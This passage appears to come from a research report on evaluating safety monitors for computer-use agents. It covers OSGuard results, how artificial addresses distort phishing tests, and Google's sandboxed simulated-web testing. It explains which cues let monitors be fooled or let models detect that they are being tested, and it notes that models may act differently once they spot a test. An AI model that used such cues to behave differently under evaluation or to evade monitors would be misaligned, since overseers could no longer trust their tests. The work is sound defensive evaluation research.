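A monitor may do badly on environment attacks because the attacker has hidden the evidence or because the monitor is poor at judging computer actions in general. OSGuard helps separate these explanations because it has no attacker. For OSGuard, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan collected 324 actions that people had labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best monitor classified 79.9 percent correctly. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, was 0.80, so its accuracy did not come from doing well on only one common label.

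They also altered ordinary desktop tasks so that the usual way of completing them would break a safety constraint, but a safe way remained. The monitors did substantially worse on actions from these runs. In these tasks, as with a counterfeit page, whether an action is safe depends on the state of the machine, but nobody is trying to disguise that state.

In full runs of 45 such tasks, an agent without a monitor completed 28 safely (62.2 percent) and 17 unsafely (37.8 percent). With the best monitor, unsafe completions fell to 15 (33.3 percent), but safe completions stayed at 28.

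An accuracy of about 80 percent on single actions thus improved results on whole tasks very little. A tester could run the same monitor on OSGuard and on a phishing benchmark. If it failed on both, the attacker's disguise would probably not explain all of its errors. The actions labelled as allowed would also provide harmless cases, though none of them replaces a genuine payment page.

### Realistic addresses

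Artificial web addresses can make a phishing test unreliable, even if it has good labels and includes genuine counterparts to its phishing sites. To make their phishing sites, Yang and colleagues copied the code of real sites, such as arXiv and GitHub, added malicious links, and served the copies from a numerical address and port. The browser marked these pages "Not secure", but the agents typically ignored the warning.

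This may make little difference to an agent that ignores addresses, but it changes the test for a monitor that checks them, as the table shows for the electricity example.

| Address of the counterfeit page | Address of the genuine page | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical address | Supplier's real address | Whether the monitor notices an obviously odd address |
| Sandbox address | Sandbox address | Little about phishing, since a correct origin check would reject both |
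| Look-alike domain | Supplier's real address | Whether the monitor can tell which site belongs to the supplier |

In the first design, a monitor that blocks all numerical addresses would score perfectly on the test but miss a look-alike domain in real use. In the second, a monitor that has an accurate record of the supplier's address would appear to raise a false alarm on every genuine page. The tester might then be tempted to turn off the origin check, which would remove the most useful evidence.

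*MirrorGuard* (2026) objects to a test that uses local copies of legitimate websites, where only the web address reveals the danger. It argues that penalising an agent for using these copies would produce too many false positives, because they look the same as the real sites and agents often start on them. The objection is reasonable for a monitor that judges appearance, but such pages are the most important ones to test for a monitor that reads the browser's address, as long as an attacker might really use the address.

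MobileVeto uses realistic domains for its phishing sites and copies the genuine service's layout, branding and form fields. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, from November 2026, explains how to do something similar on a large scale. Chrome's security team tests its browser agent on simulated websites without letting it reach the internet. The agent asks for a normal address, such as YouTube's, and the test proceeds as follows:

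1. Chrome runs inside an isolated sandbox and tries to open the address.
2. The sandbox intercepts the connection and sends it to a local proxy.
3. The proxy serves a simulated version of the site.
4. The proxy also creates a security certificate for that address, which Chrome accepts because the sandboxed browser trusts the team's own certificate authority.

Without the certificate, Chrome would treat the interception as an attack and show an error. An unencrypted connection would instead produce a "Not Secure" warning. Either message would give the agent or a monitor a clue that would be absent on the real site.

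Google wanted realistic addresses mainly because a model may act differently if it detects signs of a test. Words such as "fake-sandbox-sites" in an address could be one sign, and a site that seems unfinished could be another. Other AI agents therefore build the sites and check that forms, buttons and accessibility labels work. A monitor that uses a language model might also respond to these signs, flagging a page because its address looks like a test rather than because it detects the deception.

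Small details can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. According to Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026), Google's engineers first selected each attack with a parameter in the web address, but models often noticed it. The engineers then moved the selection into a request header, which leaves the address unchanged. Mediasat also reports that the automated system produces more than 1,000 attack variants a day for each engineer, over 30 times as many as an engineer could make by hand.

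Google describes prompt injection attacks, but the method would also work for counterfeit sites. The proxy could serve the supplier's page at its real address and a copy at a look-alike domain, both with valid certificates. Testers would not have to register the look-alike domain or risk exposing it to the public.

Some evidence would still be artificial. Every certificate would come from the same private authority, so the issuer would be useless as evidence for a monitor. A monitor that checks a domain's age or reputation would find no useful record for an invented address. If it ran outside the sandbox, it might look up the real site while the agent used the simulated one. The tester would have to supply matching records for both addresses, including a plausible registration date for the look-alike domain.
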